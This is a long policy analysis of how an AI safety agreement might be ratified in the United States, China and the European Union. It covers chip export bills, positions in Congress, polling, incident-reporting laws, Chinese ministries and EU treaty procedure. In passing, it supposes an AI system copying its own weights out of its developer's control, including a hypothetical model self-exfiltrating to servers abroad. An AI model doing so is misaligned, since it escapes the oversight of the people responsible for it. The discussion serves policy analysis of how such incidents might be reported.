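For much of 2025 the China hawks in Congress, who want to keep advanced technology from Beijing, avoided confronting Trump. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* describes Republicans who disliked the administration's chip sales but would not challenge the president's dealmaking. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, was the public exception. A spokesperson for Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Axios that Banks trusted the president's judgment on China. Banks was then promoting a milder bill that would require chipmakers to offer their products to American buyers first. The Senate put such a rule in its version of the annual defence bill, but the House did not.

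By spring 2026 Banks was leading a much stronger bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act. Its cosponsors included Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Tom Cotton, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). The bill would stop sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months. A separate bill from Cotton would require location tracking on advanced chips. A third, led by Nebraska Republican Pete Ricketts, would press allied countries to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

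The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of the tracking bill in March by 42 votes to 0 (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026). Industry groups whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google lobbied against the bills, but Anthropic did not join them. The Chinese government also protested in July, when members of Congress were moving three measures into the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

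Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a measure attached to that bill is much more likely to pass. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three measures. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, his was the last approval the sponsors needed before the text could be released. Both houses still have to pass the bill.

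If they do, Bessent will no longer be able to offer Blackwell-class chips as a side payment for a safety commitment unless Congress changes the law. The tracking rule might make a later agreement easier, because the devices that members want for catching smugglers could also help inspectors count chips, though few of the bill's supporters have that use in mind.

### What members want from talks with China

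Members of Congress who share a position on chips disagree about talks, and Semafor found that this disagreement did not follow party lines. It helps to distinguish four groups, though some members belong to two of them.

Not all hawks oppose dialogue. On 13 May 2026, as Trump travelled to Beijing, Banks wrote to Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and three other officials. He called it wholly appropriate for AI to be on the agenda but dismissed a "grand bargain" or arms control treaty as naive (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight*, 2026). He argued that China has a long record of breaking its commitments and that inspectors would find AI harder to monitor than nuclear weapons.

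Banks proposed that a policy is worth asking China to adopt if the United States would want it for its own security "even if we knew the PRC may cheat". This test resembles the "AI safety in parallel" that Sheehan recommends. An agreement that passes does not depend on verification, because the United States loses nothing by keeping its side even if China does not. But the test excludes some of the agreements that could help most, such as a mutual slowdown, which makes sense for either country only if the other slows down too.

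Safety-minded Democrats want more. On 23 September, the day before Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington, seventeen Democratic senators led by Chris Van Hollen asked Trump to seek a formal agreement on how companies develop, test and use frontier models. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they compared the task with Soviet-American arms control, a comparison that Banks had rejected. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* quotes their call for "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". Both sides accept that China might cheat, but they disagree about whether anyone could detect it in time. That is partly a technical question, which neither side answers in its letter.

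The seventeen senators also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development. No sizeable group of senators has come closer to supporting one, but asking a president to consider a pause is less of a commitment than voting for it. Seventeen is half the number of senators needed to block a treaty and about a quarter of the number needed to pass one.

Many of these Democrats are also chip hawks. In May ten Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, including Van Hollen, criticised Trump's Beijing summit for achieving almost nothing on trade, Taiwan or Ukraine. They welcomed the news of AI talks and asked for a briefing, but said the talks "cannot serve as a Trojan Horse for technological surrender" and condemned chip sales to Chinese companies. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP protested in *Select Committee Democrats Outline Priorities Ahead of Trump–Xi Meeting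 in Beijing* (2026) that the administration had not consulted Congress about what it might give up.

So the senators most in favor of a safety agreement would refuse to lift chip controls, which some analysts think China would want in return. This conflict did not arise at the Beijing summit. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reported that the leaders had left chip controls out of the summit, partly because China felt less urgency about getting them lifted.

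The deal-minded Republicans are harder to count. Steve Daines of Montana led a delegation to Beijing a week before the summit, and Particle.news' *U.S. Senators Press De‑Escalation in Beijing Ahead of Trump–Xi Summit* described the trip's purpose as steadying relations. Others defer to Trump. Their votes would probably depend more on whether the president asked for them than on the wording of an AI agreement, and a different president might not get them.

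Populist critics of AI have other concerns. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants to ban AI chatbots for minors. On the left, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on building AI data centres, which the Democratic senator Mark Warner called "idiocy", according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*. A negotiator cannot assume that these members' distrust of AI companies would lead them to support an agreement with China, because the current talks do not cover children, jobs or electricity prices. A moratorium would also do what the hawks fear, which is to slow AI development in America without requiring anything of China.

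### Mythos and the American position

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. It exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks and other companies rushed to repair them. A month later, in Beijing, Bessent announced that the United States and China would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) presents Mythos as the background to the talks.

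Members of Congress themselves connected the change to Mythos, though the timing does not prove that Mythos caused it. Banks mentioned the model repeatedly in his letter and asked what else the government needed to know about before companies released it. A bipartisan group of 32 House members wrote to the national cyber director that the lesson was "not limited to cybersecurity or to just one company", as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported. In Putnam's terms, having no agreement now looked worse, at least on the question of who could obtain such a model.

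Mythos probably narrowed the American win-set on other questions, because it showed how much a lead in AI might be worth. Bessent called keeping that lead "of utmost importance" and told CNBC that the protocol was possible only because the United States was ahead. Banks concluded that America must be first to build systems that outperform people at AI research. A senator who believes this can welcome an agreement against hackers while rejecting any limit on American laboratories.

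The export-control directive in June may also have made a mutual agreement more attractive. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four Democratic colleagues complained that sudden restrictions on American models would push customers towards Chinese ones. A rule that bound both countries would address that complaint better than one that bound only American companies. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that customers choose Chinese models mainly for their price and because engineers can adapt them, though he agreed that the administration's unpredictability made the problem worse.

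In September the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown, and the Van Hollen letter followed within days. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) noted that Trump rejected a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. The companies' call therefore made a stricter agreement easier to defend in the Senate but did not change the position of Trump, who would have to negotiate it.

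### Public opinion

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, and 8 percent said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent said too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

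Other polls that month had similar results, though the numbers differed. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. The numbers may differ because of the wording or because this poll surveyed voters instead of all adults. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans want to slow development but not stop it, which is more encouraging for supporters of a modest agreement than for supporters of a pause.

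None of these findings measures support for a treaty. The published summary of the AP-NORC survey contains no question about an international agreement or cooperation with China. On the closest item, slightly under half of adults called competing with China a highly important goal, far fewer than wanted AI kept under human control. But respondents rated each goal separately, so the survey doesn't show how many would accept some loss of advantage in return for safety. Some people who want slower AI might still oppose a treaty because they don't trust Beijing.

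To measure that support, pollsters would have to ask about a specific text, such as one that provides for mutual testing with inspectors in both countries, and then ask again after telling respondents that China might cheat. Until they do, claims about what the public would accept in a treaty are guesswork.

Public opinion on AI is also only weakly tied to party. In the AP-NORC survey, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but only 23 percent trusted the Democrats to do better than the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither party. It is unclear whether a senator who blocked an AI agreement would lose votes for it.

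### The November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that they took seven Senate seats from Republicans, giving them at least 54, and cites an Associated Press estimate of about 255 House seats. Alaska's Senate race was still undecided five days later (Washington Policy Review, 2026, *So, About That Election*). Roll Call reported that Mary Peltola then won it for the Democrats, bringing their Senate total to 55.

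From January, if every Democrat supported an AI agreement, it would still need the votes of twelve Republican senators as a treaty, or five to overcome a filibuster as an ordinary law. Trump could stop either one. Landers (2026) reports in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress* that Trump promised after the midterms both to use the veto and to work with Democrats. Overriding his veto of a bill would also take twelve Republican senators, plus about 35 House Republicans. The outgoing Congress sits until January and will decide on the chip bills.

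Democratic control matters more for oversight than for ratification. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, expects the new majorities to use investigations, spending negotiations and legislation against the administration. Democratic committee chairs could call Bessent to explain the Shenzhen understanding in public, and they could attach conditions to money for the dialogue. These steps would constrain a negotiator who has avoided defining what the incident channel covers, though none of them would give Congress a vote on the text.

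The election result is weak evidence about what voters think of an international agreement. This was the first national vote of Trump's second term, and voters had many reasons to punish the president's party. Democrats who won in Kansas or Texas did not campaign on a treaty with China, and some members of the new majority will want tighter chip controls more than they want talks.

The ballot measures on data centres are more directly about AI, but they don't settle the matter either. CNBC counted 41 in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The opponents campaigned on electricity bills, water and air pollution. A resident who votes against a noisy data centre next door may be glad to see it built elsewhere, even in a country with no AI agreement. The results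 show that voters in many places will vote against the AI industry's interests when they see a benefit for themselves. Supporters of an international agreement have not yet offered voters a benefit as concrete as a lower electricity bill.

### Duties that state law already imposes

Some of what an agreement might require is already law in California and New York. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's law, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require them to report within 72 hours. The companies have largely accepted such rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported a similar bill in Illinois. According to Axios, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that if enough big states passed matching laws, they would "de facto create a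 national standard".

New York's three-day reporting deadline makes a similar international duty easier to accept domestically. From January, large developers will have to meet that deadline whether or not the United States signs anything with China, and they will already have paid for the staff and procedures. A treaty that required the same report by the same deadline would add little cost, so developers would have less reason to lobby against it. Legislators could also point to New York's rule as a working example.

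Incident reporting also appeals to people who disagree about China. Banks asked in his letter which incidents companies should have to report immediately, and suggested the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or an AI system's attempt to copy its own weights out of the developer's control. The United States would want to know about either event even if China reported nothing, so a reporting requirement passes his test. Van Hollen's group wanted governments to monitor models as part of a formal agreement. Banks and Van Hollen's group could both vote for a reporting requirement without agreeing on arms control.

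The Trump administration and many companies have pushed for a single federal standard. This advantage could disappear if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their reporting duties, because an international agreement would then have to create those duties from scratch. Even with the state laws in place, companies report to state officials, so a federal negotiator would need authority to obtain the reports and permission from the security agencies to share anything in them. Reporting an escaped model to California is routine compliance, but Congress has never asked a company to report one to the Chinese government.

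## China: consent without a ratifying vote

On 6 November 2026, China's legislature voted on a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The result was never in much doubt, and Xi Jinping had already announced the organisation's creation in July. An analyst can learn a lot about a treaty's chances in Washington by counting senators, but in China the consent that matters comes before the vote, from Communist Party leaders, and after it, from the ministries, local governments and companies that have to carry out the agreement.

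### The formal vote

Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The committee is a small permanent body that acts for the full congress between its annual meetings. President Xi then ratifies what the committee has approved. A 1990 law lists the agreements that need the committee's approval, including treaties on borders and extradition and any treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese law. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many lesser agreements itself.

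The incident channel of September 2026 was only a political commitment, so it did not have to go before the committee. A treaty that required Chinese developers to report accidents to a foreign government would probably have to, because it could conflict with China's laws on state secrets and data exports.

The World AI Cooperation Organization moved through the formal process quickly. Representatives of 29 countries, including Foreign Minister Wang Yi for China, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The state broadcaster CCTV reported that two weeks later an assistant foreign minister, Liu Bin, hosted another ceremony for Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam. The organisation had 38 founding members by November, and China was the first to ratify. The state newspaper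 Economic Daily praised the interval of less than four months, arguing that cooperation on governing AI could not wait.

Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports the vote alongside new laws on cross-border corruption and the Antarctic. At the same meeting, the committee removed Li Lecheng as minister of industry and information technology. That ministry would help carry out almost any AI agreement. Xinhua gives no vote count for the treaty and no reason for the dismissal.

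The vote is little evidence of which agreements China would accept. Xinhua's accounts describe a headquarters and broad aims, such as making AI "beneficial, safe and fair", and mention no new duties for Chinese developers. China would find it much harder to accept a treaty that restricted its laboratories, but opponents would fight such a treaty inside the party and the ministries, long before the committee saw a text.

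### Informal consent

Putnam's broad definition of ratification suits China well. An agreement first needs the consent of the party's top leaders, above all Xi. A ministry cannot easily refuse what Xi has promised a foreign president, but it can interpret the promise narrowly, send officials with no authority to the meetings, or take months to produce a list of contacts. If enough ministries do this, China breaks its commitment without anyone in Beijing having decided to, which Putnam called involuntary defection.

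A national testing rule would also depend on local officials in cities such as Hangzhou and Shenzhen, who want their AI companies to grow. According to Asia Society, the party's Central Science and Technology Commission picks out promising local policy experiments and spreads them through the science ministry and provincial party committees.

Companies can also hinder a policy quietly. The National Data Administration, founded in 2023, has tried to list the data that large technology firms hold in order to build a national data market. Asia Society reports that the firms resisted because the data are commercially valuable. Under an agreement on AI incidents, they would be asked to explain promptly how they lost control of a model, which would be more embarrassing than disclosing what data they hold.

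### What each body can obstruct

No Chinese body both understands the risks of frontier AI and has authority over everyone who would have to reduce them. The middle column of this table follows Asia Society's survey of the Chinese system. The last column is inferred from the powers in the middle column, since none of these bodies has published its objections to an agreement.

| Body | Main powers over AI | What it could withhold |
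|---|---|---|
| Foreign Ministry | Represents China in international AI talks | Diplomatic follow-up, or a text that fits China's position at the UN |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Clears generative AI services; regulates algorithms, data and online content | Test results, and changes to its own security assessments |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Industrial policy and technical standards | Standards that would turn a promise into engineering practice |
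| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planning, investment and data centres | Figures on computing capacity, or consent to limit it |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding and innovation policy | Money and researchers for joint work on safety |
| Ministry of Commerce | Export controls and trade measures | Trade concessions tied to a deal |
| Ministries of Public Security and State Security | Network security, cybercrime and intelligence | Reports of incidents, or permission to share them |
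| People's Liberation Army | Military uses of AI | Compliance with promises about human control |

If a model at a company in Hangzhou copied itself onto servers abroad, the company would probably first tell the Cyberspace Administration of China or the network-security police. China's national computer emergency team might then investigate, while the Ministry of State Security considered what a warning would reveal to American intelligence. The officials who deal with Washington would learn of the incident only after that. Any of these bodies could delay the warning, which would be of little use if it arrived two weeks late.

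The Foreign Ministry could do little to speed this up. Chinese ministries of equal rank cannot give one another orders, and the army answers to the party's Central Military Commission rather than to the cabinet. Asia Society judges that the Foreign Ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the bodies that manage AI. The Commerce Ministry has stronger tools, but in sensitive cases the NDRC can step in above it. A diplomat may therefore make a promise in good faith that other parts of the government never agreed to keep. The army and the security ministries would also object to foreign inspectors.

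### Who has Xi's ear

Disputes between ministries go up to the party leadership, where several men each oversee part of AI policy. Cai Qi, the fifth-ranking member of the Politburo Standing Committee, runs Xi's office. He also sits on the party commission above the CAC, so Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the top quickly. But the CAC has a particular outlook, as its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department.

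Ding Xuexiang, who ranks sixth, oversees economic planning, science and technology. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing is responsible for industry and state-owned companies, and influences the rules on buying foreign AI chips for state systems. He Lifeng, another vice-premier, handles finance and the trade talks with the United States, and has allies inside the NDRC, although that agency is formally in Ding's portfolio. The army has its own channel, through small teams that look for commercial breakthroughs with military uses.

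Asia Society argues that since the 2022 party congress, Xi has deliberately balanced senior leaders against one another instead of putting one of them in charge of AI. If so, an agreement that cuts across their portfolios needs Xi's personal attention and may stall when he is occupied with something else.

Much of this account is inferred from outside, because public information covers titles, committee seats and legal mandates but not who persuades Xi, or of what. Asia Society hedges, writing that one official "could become a key player" and that the NDRC "appears" to rely on temporary task forces. The party does not publish the debates of its top leaders, so an outside analyst who sees no disagreement over AI in Beijing may be unable to observe it.

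### Testing the map: who runs the talks with Washington?

One 2026 decision allows a limited check, because two ministries described it differently in public. In mid-2026, before it was clear which Chinese body would run the new dialogue with the United States, Asia Society wrote that the choice would show how Beijing understood the problem. The Foreign Ministry had a good claim to the role because it had led the Geneva talks in 2024 and announced the new dialogue in May.

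China's trade officials handled the AI dialogue with the United States. He Lifeng led the delegation that discussed AI with Bessent in New York on 20 September, Xinhua reported. Four days later, the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson said that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism and would stay in close contact through that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

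On 28 September a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel, and that China was also willing to talk to the United States through the dialogue "and other channels" (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)).

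This fits the claim that the Foreign Ministry's mandate to speak for China does not give it control of the process, but protocol is a simpler explanation. He Lifeng was already Bessent's counterpart, so he was the natural choice once Trump had given the subject to the Treasury. He Lifeng and Wang Yi both sit on the Politburo, so rank does not settle the question either. The episode also provides no evidence about whether the CAC, the police or the army would cooperate. A better test would be who is on a Chinese delegation, especially whether it includes officials who can order a company to hand over an incident report.

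A drawback of putting AI under the trade talks is that He's team gains little from working on the hardest item when easier ones are available. George Chen, a consultant quoted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), said that farm trade was much simpler to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to start there.

### Reasons to agree and reasons to refuse

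The party has long treated control over information as essential to its survival, which makes some kinds of AI regulation easier in China than in the United States. Developers of large language models must already pass a CAC security assessment before offering them to the public. An agreement on testing before release could build on that system, whereas the American government still depends on developers to volunteer. But the CAC designed its rules mainly to control content and the market, and a chatbot that answers political questions safely might still give dangerous answers about pathogens. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* finds that the rules mostly don't anticipate what the technology will do in the longer run.

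Chinese officials have begun to include the more extreme dangers of AI in policy documents. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee and the computer emergency response team published the second version of an AI Safety Governance Framework, under the CAC's guidance. It covers loss of control over AI systems and their misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks. A Chinese negotiator could defend an agreement on these risks as Chinese policy rather than an American demand.

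Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed Washington in April 2026, also worried China. Another ChinaFile contributor reports that Chinese officials sought access to it without success, and describes both fear for the country's cyber defences and a new urgency to build similar weapons. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said that winners and losers would depend on who took the lead in using AI agents for attack and defence. Someone who accepts Zhou's view may still want to keep such tools from criminals but will not want to slow their development.

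#### Growth and chips

Economic growth is the most obvious reason for China to refuse strict limits. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) puts the value of China's core AI industries in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, or about $175 billion, and counts over 6,200 AI companies. In *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* (2025), Sheng, a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, describes China's approach as "development first, governance later" and writes that both China and the United States fear losing their chance to establish dominance. Sheng still favours a transactional dialogue with Washington, starting with small steps.

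Beijing's wish for self-reliance in chips explains some of its coolness towards American offers. Under rules issued in January 2026, Nvidia's H200 chips must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three researchers at Fudan University argue that this requirement makes China fear tampering and back doors. They add that Chinese-made AI chips already had more than 41 percent of the domestic market in 2025. They conclude that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access.

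#### The fear of a permanent lag

Chinese writers also suspect that American safety proposals serve American power. The Fudan University researchers point to Bessent's plan to put "U.S. values" into best practices and then spread them around the world. They read this as an ambition to set norms for everyone else. Zhang (2026) argues in *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* that Washington now treats access to AI models as a policy tool.

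Whether safety rules would hold China back depends on their design. If China and the United States both stopped adding computing power, the country with more chips would keep its advantage indefinitely. If they instead agreed to a ceiling on how capable models could be, the country behind could keep advancing until it reached that ceiling. Beijing should therefore prefer a common ceiling to a freeze on chips, and Washington should prefer the reverse. Sharing warnings or tests would have little effect on the gap, which may be why the two governments started with those measures.

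These articles are weaker evidence than they look, because scholars and analysts wrote them, not officials, and their readers include foreigners. They show which arguments a Chinese scholar can make in public, but not which ones prevail in private.

#### Leading the world's AI governance

Xi has a more public reason to support AI agreements. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, he described it as China's answer to the call of the Global South (the world's developing countries) and predicted it would be a milestone in the history of AI. After the ratification, according to Xinhua, the Foreign Ministry said the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation with those countries and on building up their capabilities. This agenda places few demands on Chinese laboratories and is useful for Chinese companies looking for customers.

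It is harder to reconcile with a private bargain between two superpowers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". A strict agreement between Beijing and Washington would closely resemble what Guterres warned against, and some of the organisation's members might say so.

In October, Wang Yi told American visitors that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China could then present a bilateral text as the first draft of a global one. Trump rejected global regulation in Shenzhen a month later, so he would have to deny that the same text was a draft of global rules.

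### Companies, researchers and the public

Chinese technology companies have less open influence over policy than American ones, and the attempted purchases of H200 chips show the limits of that influence. By May 2026 the US government had reportedly approved sales of up to 75,000 chips each to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. No chips had arrived when the Fudan University researchers wrote later that month. Trump said that China "chose not to" approve the purchases. The researchers replied that American licensing conditions were also to blame, so the episode is not purely a case of Beijing overruling its companies. Still, some of the country's richest firms could not get a decision from Beijing that would plainly have helped them.

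The companies may have more influence over how officials apply a rule than over whether one exists. The government needs their engineers to explain what a model can do, and their resistance to the data inventory shows that they can make a policy hard to carry out. The army's technology teams and the planning commission also have reasons to keep successful companies healthy, so an agreement that threatened to slow those companies would have opponents inside the state even if the companies did not lobby against it.

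#### CnAISDA and the safety researchers

Safety researchers reach the government mainly as advisers. Their best-known network, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), brings together existing institutions, including Tsinghua University's AI governance institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies linked to the industry ministry. Its founders presented it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Asia Society notes that the network tests no models itself, though several members do. Foreigners nonetheless often take it for China's equivalent of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body.

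Some of CnAISDA's leading figures are well placed. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, has signed joint statements with Western scientists on red lines for AI. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and his institute gives the Foreign Ministry expertise it lacks. None of them has formal authority to negotiate. CnAISDA appears to be on good terms with the main Chinese laboratories, but its testers work less closely with them than CAISI's do with American developers.

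One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on a US trade blacklist since 2025, so if a treaty relied on its testers, Washington would have to cooperate with an institution it has sanctioned. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety properly without access to it, and Americans tend to hear this as a request for their technology.

Legal scholars at three Chinese institutions have taken a slower route, drafting comprehensive AI laws that they hope will influence legislation. One draft, from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would protect employees who report safety problems and fine companies at least twelve months of the employee's wages for retaliating. ChinaFile describes a precedent in privacy law, where Zhang Xinbao, a law professor, led an expert draft in 2019 and then took part in the official drafting. The 2021 law bears some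 similarity to the earlier text. Domestic rules of this kind would make an international promise easier to keep, as state laws may do in America, but there is no sign yet that the government will adopt any of the drafts.

#### Public opinion

No published survey seems to have asked Chinese citizens about an AI agreement with the United States. Even a good survey would be hard to interpret, because criticising official policy in China can be risky. Loud nationalist voices online may not represent the wider public either. Officials' concerns are easier to observe than public opinion.

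Jobs are clearly one of the worries of China's leaders. A company in Hangzhou decided that AI could do much of the job of a man who checked the quality of a language model's work, and dismissed him when he refused a lower-paid post. A court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation. In a similar case in Beijing, an arbitration commission held that adopting AI was the company's own business decision and not an external shock. A contributor to ChinaFile sees the party's concern for social stability behind such rulings, especially when young people already struggle to find work. Unemployment might one day make the leaders more willing to slow AI down. So far, though, the courts have protected workers without asking any laboratory to slow its research, and Beijing can protect workers this way without an agreement with Washington.

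## The European Union: Commission, member states and Parliament

The European Union took more than twenty months to ratify the first AI treaty it signed, while China ratified the treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization less than four months after signing it. The EU had signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. The European Commission (which proposes and enforces EU law), the governments of the 27 member states and the elected European Parliament all had to agree to ratification. It took this long even though the treaty added little to what the EU's AI Act of 2024 already required. A more demanding agreement would also need all three to agree.

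### A game with three levels

Political scientists often describe the EU as playing a three-level game. The Commission bargains with foreign governments at Level I, and Level II has two parts. The member governments bargain with one another in Brussels over what the Commission may accept, and each also answers to a parliament, coalition partners and interest groups at home. A Danish minister, for example, needs the backing of a committee of the Danish parliament before taking a position on an important question in Brussels.

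The member states consent twice, once when they instruct the Commission and again when they decide whether to accept the agreement it negotiates. Governments that wrote the instructions are less likely to reject the result. But the instructions are a compromise among 27 countries, so a Commission negotiator who wants to make a late concession may first have to reopen that compromise.

### Treaty-making under Article 218

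Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) sets out how the EU negotiates international agreements. The Commission recommends negotiations to the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states sit. If the subject is mainly foreign and security policy, the Union's High Representative for foreign affairs makes the recommendation instead. The Council then decides whether to open talks and who will conduct them. It can give the negotiator directives, usually called the mandate, and appoint a committee of national officials whom the negotiator must consult.

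Once a text is ready, the Council decides whether to sign it, and may let parts of it apply provisionally. After signature, the Council must still adopt a decision "concluding" the agreement, and in many fields it needs Parliament's consent first. These include any field in which Parliament and the Council legislate together, as they did for the AI Act. Parliament votes yes or no and cannot amend the text. It gained most of this power from the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009. *Navigating Art. 218 TFEU Third States Accession to International Conventions* calls the change an "unprecedented strengthening" of Parliament's position.

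| Step | Who decides | The Framework Convention on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Council, on the Commission's recommendation | November 2022 |
| Negotiation | Commission, consulting national officials | Text settled in March 2024 |
| Signature | Council | Decision in August 2024, signature on 5 September |
| Consent | Parliament | 11 March 2026 |
| Conclusion | Council | 21 April 2026, ratification on 15 May |

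The Council normally acts by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 member states, together representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. It must be unanimous on subjects where EU law-making requires unanimity, including most foreign and security policy. Any member state or EU institution can ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU treaties. If the Court finds it incompatible, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states revise the treaties.

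### Exclusive, shared and national powers

The number of member states that must ratify an agreement depends on who has the power, or "competence", to make it. Where the Union has exclusive competence, as in trade, the best-known example, it joins alone and national parliaments do not vote. The Union also gains exclusive competence when an agreement might affect common rules it has already made.

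Where competence is shared, the Union and the member states can each act. The Union may conclude an agreement alone if the Council is willing, but governments often insist on joining in their own right. The agreement is then "mixed", meaning that both the Union and its members are parties to it. Every member state has to ratify a mixed agreement by its own constitutional procedure, so a text that 15 governments could have approved may need 27 national ratifications.

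The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Governments answer to their own voters for defence and intelligence, and they did not want other countries to outvote them on these matters or the Court of Justice to review their secrets. The AI Act therefore excludes systems that governments or companies use exclusively for national security.

The AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. If the Union wanted to join an incident channel like the one that the United States and China announced in September 2026, it would need an agreement to share some of these reports with them. Such an agreement would probably fall under the Union's exclusive competence, so it would need a qualified majority in the Council and Parliament's consent. If the same agreement let foreign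 inspectors into a data centre that the French army uses, France would have to consent separately.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The Commission negotiated the Framework Convention for the Union while Parliament and the Council were still writing the AI Act. Negotiators settled the treaty's text in March 2024, the same week Parliament approved the Act. The Commission had little freedom to accept terms that contradicted a law the Union's legislators were about to pass.

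The hardest dispute concerned private companies. The United States, which took part as an observer, wanted the treaty to bind only public authorities unless a country chose to include companies. Britain, Canada and Japan were sympathetic. The Commission wanted companies covered because the AI Act applies to them. The compromise requires every party to address the risks that private companies create, but each may either apply the treaty's principles to them or take "other appropriate measures".

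The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show that parties have chosen different ways to address private actors. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, Ukraine chose other measures, and the Union will apply the principles through the AI Act. All parties ratify an identical text, as Putnam's theory requires, but they take on different duties under it. This widened the range of governments that could sign, but it also makes it hard to predict from the treaty what any one of them will do about a company such as OpenAI.

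When Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice-president, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that "the European Artificial Intelligence Act goes global", as Eunews reported. That was a fair claim about the Union's own obligations, because the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) provides that the Union will implement the treaty exclusively through the AI Act and other existing EU law. Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

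#### One party, 27 governments

Because the Convention overlaps heavily with the AI Act, the Council concluded that the Union had exclusive competence and that only the Union should become a party. The member governments gave up separate ratification but can still oversee the Commission. Each may send a representative with the Union's delegation to meetings of the parties, and the Council is to help shape any position, "whatever its nature", that the Commission takes there.

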